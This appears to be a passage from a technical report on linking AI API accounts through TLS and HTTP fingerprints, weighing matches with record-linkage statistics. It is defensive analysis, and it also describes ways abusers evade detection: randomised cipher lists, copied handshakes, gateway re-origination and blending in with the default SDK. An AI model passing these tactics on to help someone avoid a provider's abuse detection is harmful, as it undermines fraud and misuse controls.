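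Li and colleagues identified the tools with less certainty than Anderson and McGrew did. They captured fingerprints themselves for Go, wget, curl and several browsers. For the rest, they relied on the most common User-Agent that named a tool. They reasoned that a Python bot might pose as Chrome but would gain nothing by posing as curl.

Shared libraries were useful to these researchers because they wanted to catch false browser claims and did not need to tell one Go program from another. They found that 27,860 of the 30,233 addresses claiming to be Chrome or Firefox had another client's handshake. The paper reports this share as 86.2%, but its counts give 92%. An API provider could not use the same check to identify which of the many people with a Go program made the false claim.

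The honeysites attracted anyone scanning the web for weakly protected sites. Paying API customers have no reason to do this, and they use different libraries, so the 86% share for Go is weak evidence about an AI provider's traffic.

### Millions of fingerprints, but not millions of programs

In 2024, Bocharov and Martinetti reported in *Advancing Threat Intelligence* that Cloudflare analyses over 15 million different JA4 values a day, from more than 500 million User-Agents and billions of addresses. The other live networks had far fewer fingerprints.

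| Where | When | Traffic | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university campus | October 2017 to August 2018 | 11 billion connections | 230,000 |
| Anderson and McGrew's main site | July 2019 to June 2020 | 13 billion sessions | 9,312 |
| Li and colleagues' honeysites | January to August 2020 | 10.2 million requests | 558 |
| Cloudflare | One day in 2024 | Not stated | Over 15 million |

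These numbers don't measure how many programs exist. Of the 230,000 fingerprints on the campus network, more than 206,000 appeared only once, and most of those came from a single internet scanner that sent apparently random ClientHellos. Twelve fingerprints accounted for more than half of all connections. Anderson and McGrew counted only sessions that a company computer had logged, so outside scanners could not inflate their total. Cloudflare receives scanner traffic from everywhere. JA4 sorts the cipher list, but a client that sends random ciphers still gets a new value each time because the contents of the list change.

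A count of fingerprints can also depend on how they are computed. CHEQ, which sells bot protection, reports an extreme case from its own traffic in *The Story of TLS Fingerprints*. More than 50 million different JA3 hashes from one browser engine became a single value once the company sorted the extensions.

Cloudflare's totals work out at about 33 User-Agents for each JA4 value, but this is not a count of programs, because one program can send many different User-Agents. Li and colleagues recorded 44 addresses that each sent more than 50 User-Agents, and traced the requests from each address to one or two tools. The average also hides differences between fingerprints. If most of the 15 million JA4 values come from only one or two unusual connections each, the common ones must have far more than 33 User-Agents.

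The company's statistics on individual fingerprints are more useful than its totals. For each JA4 value, Cloudflare computes figures from the last hour of its worldwide traffic and gives them to customers who use its bot protection. Bocharov and Martinetti print this example for Chrome on Linux:

| Statistic | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `browser_ratio_1h` | 0.942 | 94.2% of requests with this fingerprint had a browser's User-Agent |
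| `h2h3_ratio_1h` | 0.987 | 98.7% used HTTP/2 or HTTP/3 |
| `cache_ratio_1h` | 0.534 | Cloudflare could have stored and reused 53.4% of the responses |
| `reqs_quantile_1h` | 1 | The fingerprint had more requests than practically any other |

Even for a current browser, about 6% of the requests had a User-Agent for something else. These requests may have come from other programs that contain Chrome's code, or from bots that control Chrome and change its User-Agent.

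Cloudflare also ranks fingerprints by the number of addresses and User-Agents behind them, which is closer to what a provider would want to know before linking two accounts. If a fingerprint comes from very few addresses worldwide, a match between two accounts deserves attention. A low rank alone is weaker evidence, because the rankings cover the entire web. The fingerprint of one Python release might look fairly rare next to Chrome's and still be the most common one on an AI provider's servers.

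### The count an AI provider would need

To judge a match, a provider needs to know what share of its own accounts has each fingerprint. None of these measurements includes that share. Anderson and McGrew counted programs on company computers, Li and colleagues counted addresses, and Cloudflare's published figures cover all of its traffic, without a separate figure for AI APIs.

The provider could produce the count fairly easily, since every request carries an API key and the provider's edge servers receive the ClientHello whenever a customer connects directly. It would list the fingerprints each account used in a month, then count the accounts for each fingerprint. It should count accounts rather than requests, because one customer with a busy program may make more calls than 10,000 others combined. It would also have to exclude accounts that connect through a gateway, because their connections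 would show the gateway's fingerprint.

The result would change with each major software release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's Python libraries normally use Python's built-in TLS module for the handshake, so their customers' fingerprints should depend mainly on the installed versions of Python and OpenSSL. If most customers run one of a few popular container images, most of the Python accounts could share a handful of fingerprints.

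## What a shared fingerprint says about two accounts

Statistical offices faced a similar problem long before AI providers did. They had to work out which entries in two files described the same person, even though clerks misspelled names and many people had the same name. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), by Fellegi and Sunter of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, showed how to weigh such evidence. Their method also works for accounts and fingerprints.

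### Two probabilities and one weight

Say a provider has closed one account for misuse and finds a second account with the same fingerprint. The value of the match depends on two probabilities:

- **m** is the chance that the second account would match if the same actor ran both.
- **u** is the chance that it would match if someone unrelated ran it.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the free record-linkage program Splink, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. For fingerprints, m is below 1 because an actor may upgrade only half their machines or send some traffic through a gateway, and u is the share of unrelated accounts that have the fingerprint.

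The match weight combines the two:

`match weight = log2(m/u)`

Bits measure the strength of the evidence from a shared fingerprint, and each extra bit doubles the odds that one actor runs both accounts. Fellegi and Sunter observe that "the rarer the name the larger the weight". Two records with the surname Smith are weak evidence of one person because the name is common, and the default fingerprint of a popular SDK is weak evidence of one actor for the same reason.

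A mismatch also has a weight, log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. If m is 0.9 and 20% of unrelated accounts have the fingerprint, a match adds 2.2 bits and a mismatch subtracts 3. But if the actor varies the software and m falls to 0.5, a mismatch subtracts only 0.7 bits. Fellegi and Sunter give a missing name a weight of zero. An account that always connects through a gateway should also get zero, because the provider never sees the client's own TLS fingerprint.

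The value of m also depends on how the provider compares fingerprints. Fayolle and colleagues note that some tools have one JA4 value over TCP and another over QUIC. If a program makes half of its connections over each protocol, two randomly chosen connections will match only half the time. A provider can raise m by comparing all the fingerprints that each account used in a month, but this also raises u, because longer lists overlap more often by chance.

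### A worked example with a million accounts

In an illustrative example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and one actor runs 100 of them. The provider has identified one of the 100 and is looking for the other 99. With m = 0.9, about 89 of those will have the same fingerprint as the first. The number of unrelated accounts that also have it depends on the software.

| | Default SDK fingerprint | Rare client |
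|---|---|---|
| Share of unrelated accounts that have it (u) | 20% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Match weight | 2.2 bits | 15.5 bits |
| Matching accounts of the actor | 89 | 89 |
| Matching accounts of other people | About 200,000 | 20 |
| Share of matches that are correct | 0.04% | 82% |

The actor's accounts are 4.5 times more likely than other accounts to match the default fingerprint. But there are so many more unrelated accounts that over 2,000 of them match for each match that belongs to the actor.

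Splink represents this starting point as a prior weight, log2(λ/(1 − λ)), where λ is the probability of a link before anyone looks at the fingerprint. Here λ is 99 in 999,999, so the prior weight is −13.3 bits. Adding the match weight gives a total M of −11.1 bits for the default fingerprint and about 2.2 bits for the rare client. The formula 2^M/(1 + 2^M) converts these totals into the percentages in the last row.

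In this example, a link is more likely to be wrong than right if the evidence for it is worth less than 13.3 bits. To be 99% sure of a link, the provider needs 19.9 bits. With m = 0.9, a fingerprint provides that much evidence only if fewer than one unrelated account in the million would have it.

The 82% share of correct matches also depends on how many accounts the actor has, which the provider usually doesn't know. If the actor had only one other account, the match weight would still be 15.5 bits, but the provider could expect 0.9 correct matches and 20 wrong ones, so the share would drop to 4%.

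The provider also cannot measure u exactly, because its logs would not separate the actor's 90 accounts with the rare client from the 20 others. If the provider assumed that all 110 were unrelated, it would calculate a weight of 13.0 bits instead of 15.5. A large actor therefore makes its own fingerprint look more common than it is among other customers.

Research on browsers confirms that linking becomes harder as the population grows. *Who Touched My Browser Fingerprint?* (Li and Cao, 2020) tested FP-Stalker, a program designed to recognise a browser after its fingerprint has changed. When the number of stored fingerprints increased from 100,000 to a million, the F1 score of the rule-based version fell from 86.1% to 75.9%, even though the program could return ten candidates each time.

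### Why the weights of different layers do not add up

Fellegi and Sunter add up the weights of separate features, such as name and address. This is correct only if the features are independent, both for records of the same person and for records of different people. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* gives city and postcode as an example of dependent features. The postcode nearly always determines the city, so a match on both is hardly better evidence than a match on the postcode alone.

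The TLS fingerprint, header order and SDK version of an API client are related in the same way, because one installation determines all three.

In another illustrative case, 10% of unrelated accounts have a certain SDK version, 25% have that version's header order and 20% have its TLS fingerprint, and m is 0.9 for each. The separate weights are 3.2, 1.8 and 2.2 bits, or 7.2 in total. Adding them assumes that only 0.5% of unrelated accounts, or 5,000 in a million, match on all three.

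Most accounts with that SDK version also use the HTTP library and Python release that usually come with it. If 90% of them have the same header order, and 80% of those have the same TLS fingerprint, then 7.2% of unrelated accounts match on everything, which is 72,000 accounts rather than 5,000.

The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities:

`P(S, H, T) = P(S) × P(H given S) × P(T given S and H)`

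S, H and T stand for matches on SDK version, header order and TLS fingerprint. The provider applies the formula to accounts of the same actor to get m, and to unrelated accounts to get u.

| Match on | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDK version | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.2 bits |
| Header order, given the same SDK version | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.1 bits |
| TLS fingerprint, given both of the above | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.3 bits |
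| All three | 0.86 | 0.072 | 3.6 bits |

When two accounts share an SDK version, a matching header order and TLS fingerprint together add less than half a bit of evidence that the accounts are linked. A provider that added the separate weights of these signals, as if they were independent, would overstate the odds of a link by a factor of about twelve.

The provider can treat the three values as one and count how many accounts have the whole combination, instead of estimating each step. The count is less reliable for rare combinations, especially if the provider examines only a sample. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen accounts has a combination, 300 in a million could still have it.

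In *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013) measured the effect on real records. They looked for duplicates among 779,466 patients of a county health department, comparing only records with the same first and last name. Telephone numbers and zip codes agreed together more often than they would if they were independent. The researchers found 1,152 matches when they ignored this and 1,082 when they corrected for it. They thought the uncorrected method had probably merged the records of different patients, but they did not check which of the 70 extra matches were wrong.

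Correcting for dependence between fields matters most when the evidence is weak. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of record linkage, describes an experiment in which modelling this dependence improved accuracy for fields that distinguished people poorly but made little difference for fields that distinguished them well. Fellegi and Sunter also expected their method to tolerate some dependence if the files held enough identifying information, but default API fingerprints hold very little.

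Dependence can also give a combination more weight than the sum of its parts' separate weights. Suppose 10% of accounts send the labels of a Python SDK and 30% have the HTTP/2 fingerprint of Go's standard client. If the two were independent, 30,000 accounts in a million would have both. But Python programs don't use Go's HTTP client, so the true number might be 50. If 80% of the actor's accounts match on the combination, its weight is 14 bits, compared with 4.8 from adding the separate weights. Before relying on that weight, the provider would have to check whether a popular gateway written in Go produces the same combination.

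Mismatches can also be double-counted. *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to record linkage and population size problems* (2010) points out that a single cause can make several fields disagree in two records of one person. If an actor uses one account on a Mac and another on a Linux server, the accounts may differ in every layer, and a provider that added all the negative weights would count one difference several times.

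### Accounts that change together

Thousands of accounts may share the latest SDK version, but far fewer will have switched to it in the same hour. If customers move to a new version evenly over 30 days (720 hours), an unrelated account has a 1 in 720 chance of switching in any particular hour. If an actor's accounts switch together 60% of the time, a shared hour is 8.8 bits of evidence that the same actor controls both accounts.

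Real upgrades are spread much less evenly over time. Li and Cao studied 1.3 million browsers that visited a European website over eight months. Updates peaked after each new browser release and then continued for months. If 5% of customers switch in the first hour after a release, two accounts switching in that hour is only 3.6 bits of evidence. A shared upgrade three weeks later, when few others are switching, is stronger evidence. To calculate u, the provider should divide the number of accounts that switched during the hour by the number that still had the old version when the hour began.

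Changes in fingerprints can link accounts whose fingerprints never match. Li and Cao recorded only the difference between each browser's new fingerprint and its previous one. The same update produces the same difference in two browsers, even if one has an extra font. In API traffic, an actor's Mac and Linux programs may have different TLS fingerprints but move to the same SDK version within a minute of each other.

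Several values that change at once may have one cause. On some Windows machines, Li and Cao saw Chrome's graphics and audio values change together, probably because both depended on Microsoft's DirectX software. Similarly, a new container image can replace Python, the TLS library and the SDK in one step, so the provider should count the resulting changes as one coincidence.

Automatic updates can cause the fingerprints of unrelated accounts to change at the same time. According to Anthropic's setup guide, the standard installation of Claude Code downloads new versions in the background and switches to them the next time the user starts the program. Users receive releases immediately unless they choose a channel that is about a week behind. Anthropic's summary for 18–22 May 2026 covers versions 2.1.143 to 2.1.149, so someone who restarted the program often could have changed versions several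 times in those five days, and each change could have coincided with one on an unrelated account.

Cloud companies also update their customers' software. AWS Lambda is an Amazon service that runs code without customers having to manage a server. AWS's *Understanding how Lambda manages runtime version updates* explains that Lambda by default updates the language software that a customer's program runs on. Customers who keep this setting can't determine when the updates happen, according to AWS's *Managing runtime updates at scale for Lambda*. The updates reach different regions at different times, so unrelated customers in one region may change together, while one actor's programs in two regions may change days apart.

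An automatic update is unlikely to explain an unusual change, such as two API accounts returning to the same old SDK version within ten minutes. Li and Cao saw no users go back to an older operating system. The provider should still check whether a bug in the newer SDK version made other customers go back too.

Repeated coincidences need the same caution as matching layers. Two accounts that change fingerprints at the same time on three occasions may belong to one actor, or to two people whose systems both rebuild their software at midnight. If the two systems rebuild on the same schedule, the second and third coincidences add little evidence to the first.

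### Container images, tutorials and employers

A rare fingerprint may belong to a small group of people who got their software from the same place. In the worked example, the 20 unrelated accounts with the rare client might all use a container image that one research group published. Nearly all users of the image would then match each other in every layer. u is 1 in 50,000 across the whole provider but close to 1 among users of the image, so a match between two of them has practically no weight.

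Tutorials can change u quickly. If a popular video recommends an unusual HTTP setting, the number of unrelated accounts that use it might grow from 20 to 2,000 in a week. The match weight would fall from 15.5 to 8.8 bits, and a provider that updated its counts monthly would keep using the old figure.

Employers are the most difficult case because they influence so many signals at once. Anthropic lets organisations set the update channel for Claude Code and the range of versions that employees may run, so colleagues with separate accounts may have the same fingerprint and upgrade at the same time. They may also share an office network and a company payment card. A provider that added up the weights of these signals would be almost certain that the accounts were linked. They are linked in one sense, since the company is a single actor, but one employee's misuse is a poor reason to close everyone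 else's accounts.

False links can spread from one pair of accounts to many. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* explains that if accounts A and B belong to the same actor, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) warns that judging each pair separately can produce chains of links. If each link in a chain of five has an 82% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 37% of the time. One wrong link could also join the actor's 100 accounts to a company's 300. Comparing each new account with both the account the provider closed and the latest addition to the chain would catch some of these mistakes.

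### When to review and when to act

Fellegi and Sunter classify pairs above an upper threshold as links, pairs below a lower one as non-links, and the rest as possible links, which a person checks. Because manual checking is expensive, their rule keeps this last group as small as possible for the error rates the user chooses.

Those error rates can be misleading here. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) defines the false positive rate as the probability that the method calls a non-matching pair a match. For the rare client this rate is 0.002%, but 18% of the matches in the worked example are wrong. The 18% is the relevant figure for a provider deciding whether to close accounts.

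The right threshold for action depends on how much harm each mistake does. If closing an honest customer's account does nine times as much harm as leaving an abusive one open, the provider should close an account only when the probability of a link is above 90%. The rare client's 82% is too low for closure but high enough to justify a review. Staff can check 109 accounts and would expect about 89 of them to belong to the actor, but they could not check 200,000 accounts to find the same 89.

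On this basis, a provider might treat common combinations as follows:

| Evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Same default fingerprint, header order and SDK version | None |
| The same, and both accounts upgraded on release day | None |
| Same rare client | Review |
| Same default fingerprint, and both accounts returned to an old version in the same hour | Review |
| Same rare client and same payment card, with no sign of a common employer or reseller | Action |

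A shared payment card adds strong evidence because it does not depend on the client software. Suppose an actor's accounts share a card 30% of the time, and only one unrelated account in 100,000 has the same card. Together, the card and the rare client then give a 99.9% probability that the same actor controls both accounts, even if the actor has only one other account. The calculation fails if a reseller supplied both the client and the card, so the provider has to rule that out before closing any accounts.

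Milder measures need less certainty. If a temporary usage limit would harm an honest customer about as much as it would help against an abusive one, it is justified once the probability of abuse exceeds 50%. The rare client alone could then be enough evidence to limit the account while someone reviews it.

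## Upgrades, custom clients and imitation

Suppose a provider closes an account in July and the same actor opens another in September. Whether the two accounts' fingerprints match depends partly on how the actor's software changed in between. Often the only change is an update.

### Upgrades

Python and Node leave most of the ClientHello to OpenSSL, so an OpenSSL update can change their fingerprints. Node's standard builds include their own copy, while Python on Linux normally uses the operating system's.

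According to its release notes, OpenSSL 3.5.0, released in April 2025, changed the key-exchange groups offered by every client with default settings. It now prefers hybrid groups, which combine a post-quantum method with an older one, and omits some groups that hardly anyone used. This changes the JA3 fingerprint but not JA4. The new version also sends key-exchange values for two groups at once, X25519MLKEM768 and X25519, but neither fingerprint records which groups those values belong to.

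Seven patch releases had followed by June 2026. They fixed bugs and security holes, and their release notes list no change that would alter what a client offers by default, so a customer who installed all seven should have kept the same fingerprint.

Ubuntu's *OpenSSL 3.5.0 release for Questing Quokka* announces the new groups for a version of Ubuntu Linux. A Python program that uses the system's OpenSSL gets a new JA3 when its owner upgrades Ubuntu, even if the Python and SDK versions stay the same. The SDK's X-Stainless headers report the Python version but not the OpenSSL version, so JA3 can separate two accounts with identical X-Stainless values. A new Ubuntu release often includes a new Python version, which changes those values too.

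Go has its own TLS library and releases a new version every six months. The release notes for Go 1.27 (Go, 2026), 1.26, 1.25 and 1.24 show how often the defaults change.

| Go version | Change to the default ClientHello | JA3 | JA4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 (February 2024) | Drops ciphers with RSA-only key exchange | New | New |
| 1.23 (August 2024) | Drops 3DES ciphers | New | New |
| 1.24 (February 2025) | Adds X25519MLKEM768 in place of an experimental version | New | Same |
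| 1.25 (August 2025) | Drops SHA-1 signature types | Same, unless the extensions also changed | New |
| 1.26 (February 2026) | Adds two more hybrid groups | New | Same |
| 1.27 (August 2026) | Adds three post-quantum signature types | Same | New |

All six releases changed at least one of the two fingerprints. In version 1.25, clients stopped advertising the SHA-1 types in the ClientHello, according to a commit message in Go's code repository. This changes JA4_c.

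Go (2024), a source file that the developers still update, gives the order of the groups, so it's possible to work out that field of the JA3 string:

- Go 1.24 and 1.25: `4588-29-23-24-25`
- Go 1.26 and 1.27: `4588-4587-4589-29-23-24-25`

If the actor's program moved from Go 1.26 to 1.27 between July and September, the two accounts have different JA4 values but should still have the same JA3. After a move from 1.25 to 1.26, the JA3 values would differ and the JA4 values would match. A provider that stores both fingerprints can track the program through either upgrade, but one that stores only JA4 could not track it through the upgrade to 1.27.

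The same file has two cipher orders, one with AES first and one with ChaCha20 first. Go picks between them based on the machine's hardware, as Chromium does, so each Go version can have two JA3 values but only one JA4.

Some Go programs kept their old ciphers for years because, until version 1.27, a programmer could restore them with a setting or by declaring an older Go version in the project's configuration file. Two programs built with the same compiler could therefore send different cipher lists. Go 1.27 removed these options, so rebuilding an old project with it may change both fingerprints even if the project's code hasn't changed.

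Browser updates can have the same effect. Firefox's JA3 and JA4 fingerprints both changed between versions 136 and 147. Fayolle and colleagues trace the difference to one extension, compress_certificate, which probably arrived with an update to Firefox's TLS library.

Across a whole network, these changes are constant. Anderson and McGrew were still finding 10 to 20 new fingerprints a day after almost a year. A single customer's fingerprint changes less often and might last more than a year on OpenSSL, or about six months on Go if the customer installs every release.

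### Custom clients

Rewriting a Python script in Go changes its TLS fingerprint, header order and SDK labels. For a program that only sends prompts and saves the answers, the rewrite takes perhaps an afternoon. The reason may be innocent, such as speed or a colleague's preference for Go. Whatever the reason, if the program also moves to a new account, a provider that compares only fingerprints will miss the link to the old one.

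The rewritten script looks like every other program with Go's default settings, so it isn't conspicuous. Someone who also changes those settings may stand out much more. For example, Go 1.27 supports a purely post-quantum group called MLKEM1024 but leaves it off by default. Turning it on adds one number to the list of groups, which changes JA3 but not JA4.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a provider's million accounts use Go's defaults and 40 accounts turn on MLKEM1024. With m again at 0.9, the match weight is 4.2 bits for two accounts that share the default JA4 and 14.5 bits for two that share the unusual JA3. The programmer probably turned on MLKEM1024 for stronger encryption, but doing so gave their accounts a JA3 about 1,250 times rarer among the provider's customers than the default JA4.

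Other customers become distinctive by removing options. For example, a bank's security team might allow only two ciphers. But many banks may follow the same published guide, so the provider would need to count how many accounts send that short list before attributing it to one bank.

Library developers can also remove such traces. Since version 1.24, Go has ignored the programmer's ordering of key-exchange groups and used its own. A team that had listed them in an unusual order had an unusual JA3 fingerprint until it upgraded. After that, only its choice of groups could distinguish it.

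### Random cipher lists

Some clients change their fingerprint on every connection to avoid recognition. Akamai's *Bots Tampering With TLS to Avoid Detection* describes how attackers began to do this on a large scale. They randomised the cipher list in each ClientHello, mostly when visiting airline, banking and dating websites.

| Date | Distinct TLS fingerprints |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | 18,652 |
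| End of October 2018 | 255 million |
| End of February 2019 | 1,355,334,179 |

Akamai describes the last step as a rise of nearly 20%, but by its own figures the count grew more than fivefold.

These totals are weak evidence of how many attackers there were. A client that shuffles only 13 ciphers can send them in 6.2 billion orders, so one program could have produced all 1.36 billion values. JA4 sorts the ciphers, so all of those orders would have the same JA4_b. Sorting would not help against a client that also picks which ciphers to send at random, because 31 ciphers allow about 2.1 billion selections, each with its own JA4_b.

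Exact matching fails against such a client because its fingerprints don't repeat. A provider that blocks the fingerprint of one bad connection will probably never see that fingerprint again. Akamai put its August count at 0.00000159% of all potential fingerprints, which implies a total of about 1.2 trillion. The billion values counted in February were about 0.1% of that total, so the attackers still had many more available.

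The random values are alike in that no ordinary software sends them. Before the attacks, a few fingerprints each appeared in more than 30% of the traffic Akamai saw, and most belonged to common browsers and operating systems. A random cipher list almost never matches one of these, or the default list of any known library.

An API provider could easily detect an account that randomises its ciphers, because the API key links the account's connections. Over 1,000 connections, an ordinary account might produce three or four JA4 values, while one that randomises its ciphers might produce nearly 1,000. JA4 is better than JA3 for this count because honest clients that shuffle their TLS extensions, as Chrome does, produce a new JA3 value on every connection.

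Randomising ciphers is then itself a kind of fingerprint. If one account in 10,000 does it, two accounts that both do it have a match weight of 13.1 bits. That is just short of the 13.3 bits at which a link became as likely as not in the earlier example with a million accounts. Such a match would justify reviewing the accounts but not closing them, since the two customers may have downloaded the same tool.

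Random cipher lists can even reveal the client's TLS library. Akamai concluded with high certainty that a Java-based tool carried out the attacks. Only a limited number of TLS libraries exist, and each lets its users change different things. Akamai doesn't publish the analysis, but one method would be to pool the ciphers from many connections, since a client can usually offer only ciphers that its library supports. If the client includes each of 30 ciphers half the time, the chance that any of them is still missing after 20 connections is less than 0.003%. A provider that had stored the ciphers, and not just their hashes, would then have the library's complete list.

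Randomising the ciphers also leaves the extensions, header order and SDK labels unchanged. Unless the programmer changes those too, the provider can still use them to compare accounts.

### False names

Changing what a client says about itself is far easier than changing how it connects, and many attackers change only what it says. Security companies have recently caught large numbers of them posing as AI crawlers, the programs AI companies use to collect web pages. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports more than 6 million such requests, sent to find passwords and other private files that website owners had left exposed by mistake. This is a count of requests, so a few busy scanners could have sent them all.

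GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Posing as AI Crawlers* (2026) gives more detail about one group. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, scanners at 824 addresses used the names of six crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Their User-Agent for Anthropic's ClaudeBot matched the real one exactly, but the rest of the request was different. The table decodes the first part of the JA4H fingerprint of the real ClaudeBot and of the impostors.

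| | Real ClaudeBot | Impostors |
|---|---|---|
| JA4H_a | `ge11nn080000` | `ge11nn05enus` |
| Method and version | GET over HTTP/1.1 | GET over HTTP/1.1 |
| Headers | 8 | 5 |
| Accept-Language | None | American English |

All six names arrived with the impostors' fingerprint, although they belong to four different companies. Over 90 days, GreyNoise saw more than 1,500 User-Agents with this fingerprint, most of them from ordinary browsers. One of the six names, Google-Extended, appeared in 263,849 sessions. Those sessions can be identified as fake without the fingerprint, because no Google crawler uses that name. Publishers put it in robots.txt to opt out of AI training.

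The shared fingerprint identifies an HTTP client, which any number of people may use, so it doesn't show that one actor was behind all 1,500 User-Agents. GreyNoise recommends using it for investigation, not for blocking. The six names came from the same 824 addresses in almost identical volumes, which is stronger evidence that they belong together.

A comparison of addresses settled the matter. AI companies publish the addresses that their crawlers use, and none of the 824 was on the lists. An API provider can't do this with its customers, because honest customers may call from anywhere. But unlike a website owner, it publishes the SDK, so it can run every release and record the genuine header order and the usual handshakes. If a request is labelled as coming from version 1.0.0 of the Python library but its headers are in a different order, either a different client sent it or another machine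 rewrote it on the way.

Contradictions were also common on the honeysites of 2020, where about 92% of the IP addresses with traffic labeled as Chrome or Firefox sent another program's TLS handshake. The other 2,373 were probably bots too, but their handshakes didn't show it, because the bots were either running a real browser or imitating one well.

Any count of detected disguises misses the successful ones, which are recorded as honest visitors. The honeysites are an exception only because the researchers knew in advance that every visitor was a bot.

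*When Handshakes Tell the Truth* recommends handshake anomalies as a sign of non-human traffic. That is useful to a website but not to an API provider, whose callers are all programs. If a handshake contradicts what the client claims to be, the provider learns that the claim is false, but not who the customer is or whether they have done anything wrong.

Disguises that change several things can introduce new contradictions. One agent that Fayolle and colleagues tested has two modes for avoiding detection. They hardly affected its TLS fingerprint, and its A-score for JA4 was between 0.82 and 0.83 with and without them. One mode also reported an older browser version and sent made-up referrer URLs.

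Google's reCAPTCHA let the agent through normally but blocked it in both disguise modes. Cloudflare's free bot filter blocked the agent normally but let it through in both modes. The researchers conclude that such modes often make agents easier to detect. That was true for reCAPTCHA, but the modes helped the agent get past Cloudflare's filter.

### Imitating a common client

A more careful actor copies another client's ClientHello as well as its labels. Existing software can do this, and if the copy is good, the provider sees the imitated client's fingerprint. A match between two accounts then shows only that each used that client or something that imitates it.

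People who defend websites argue that fingerprints are still worth checking because imitation takes effort. Stevens acknowledges that attackers copy the handshakes of trusted clients, but says that getting past JA3 checks takes them extra work. According to Akamai, some parts of a client's TLS behaviour are trivial to change, while others require a deep understanding of the software. Fayolle and colleagues think it is currently difficult to fake every layer consistently.

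Critics can answer that only the first person has to make this effort. Once somebody has written a library that imitates a browser, everyone else can install it without understanding TLS. The defenders' own work supports this, since Stevens and his colleagues used an existing library to build the test client that exposed ja3er's errors.

The critics seem to be right about the handshake, which is a fixed list that one person can copy and share with everyone. The defenders have a better case when a provider compares several layers, because an imitator has to get each one right and keep them all consistent.

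Imitators also have to keep the copy up to date. A copy of a Go program's handshake made in January 2026 would have had the wrong JA3 once the original moved to Go 1.26 in February, and the wrong JA4 once it moved to Go 1.27 in August. An old handshake is suspicious when the client's labels name a release that never had that handshake. Its age alone is not suspicious, because many honest customers are slow to upgrade.

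If the maintainers of a shared imitation library missed an update, every account that relied on it would show the same outdated combination of handshake and labels. If 500 unrelated accounts in a million showed that combination, a match on it would have a weight of 10.8 bits. That is a good deal of evidence that two accounts use the same library, but in the earlier example they would still be more likely to belong to different people. Fayolle and colleagues suggest that websites may come to rely more on cryptographic proof of what a client is, which would not depend on a handshake that anyone can copy.

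Most of this argument concerns bots that need to pass for a browser. An actor with several API accounts can blend in much more easily by installing the provider's official SDK and keeping the default settings. The SDK is free, its handshake and labels are genuine, and it receives updates in the usual way. In the worked example, 20% of unrelated accounts had the default fingerprint, so a match on it provided only 2.2 bits of evidence. An actor who follows the provider's installation guide gets this protection even without trying to hide.

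## Gateways, resellers and cloud platforms between client and provider

A customer can change the fingerprint a provider sees without touching the client program. It is enough to send the requests through a machine that ends the TLS connection and opens a new one. This is TLS re-origination, and it takes four steps:

1. The client completes a handshake with the intermediary, which receives the client's ClientHello.
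2. The intermediary decrypts the request and can read or change the headers and the body.
3. It opens its own connection to the provider, with a ClientHello from its own TLS library and, if it uses HTTP/2, its own SETTINGS frame.
4. It sends the request on with whichever of the client's headers it has kept.

When a Python script connects through a gateway written in Go, the provider sees Go's TLS handshake. Most customers who connect this way are not hiding anything. Their employer may use the gateway to inspect traffic or divide the bill between departments.

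### Proxies that only relay encrypted bytes

*A Survey of HTTPS Traffic and Services Identification Approaches* (2020) contrasts proxies that decrypt HTTPS with those that tunnel it "blindly". A tunneling proxy only copies bytes in each direction, so the client carries out its TLS handshake with the provider. The provider sees the proxy's IP address but receives the client's own ClientHello, HTTP/2 settings and headers.

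In the honeysite study by Fayolle and colleagues, some cloud agents connected through residential proxies. BrowserUse's normal cloud mode arrived from 35 networks, yet 126 of its 128 ClientHellos had the same JA4, and the other two differed only by the session-resumption extension. Skyvern arrived from 34 networks and also had just two JA4 values, one for new sessions and one for resumed sessions. All these values look like those of Chromium-based browsers, so the handshakes probably came from the agents' browsers and passed through the proxies unchanged.

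An actor who buys residential proxies to make ten accounts look like ten households therefore keeps the same TLS fingerprint on all ten.

### Proxies that decrypt traffic for inspection

Many companies use proxies to inspect their employees' encrypted traffic for malware and leaked documents. *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how such a proxy intercepts connections from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and answers in place of `api.openai.com` with a certificate signed by the company. If the agent doesn't trust the company's root certificate, the connection fails. If it does, the proxy opens a separate TLS session to OpenAI, which sees the proxy's handshake instead of the agent's. According to Anthropic, Claude Code works with inspection products such as CrowdStrike Falcon and Zscaler without extra configuration once their root certificate is in the operating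 system's store.

The largest study of this practice predates AI APIs. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric et al., 2017) examined 7.75 billion handshakes from 2015 and 2016 for connections whose ClientHello could not have come from the browser named in the User-Agent header.

| Where they measured | Share of connections intercepted |
|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% |
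| Cloudflare, US end users | 10.9% |

A few products accounted for much of this traffic. The ten most common interception fingerprints covered 69% of the intercepted connections at the update servers and the shopping sites, and 42% at Cloudflare. The researchers counted about 5,200 different User-Agents behind the single fingerprint of Blue Coat's corporate proxy.

These fingerprints distinguished nearly all of the 104 products the researchers examined. Only eight shared a fingerprint, all of them unwanted software built with the same kit. A provider that recognises Blue Coat's handshake can tell that a customer's network uses a Blue Coat proxy, but not which company runs the network. However, many corporate products let administrators choose their own ciphers, and a company that does so may have its own fingerprint, which all its employees' accounts would share.

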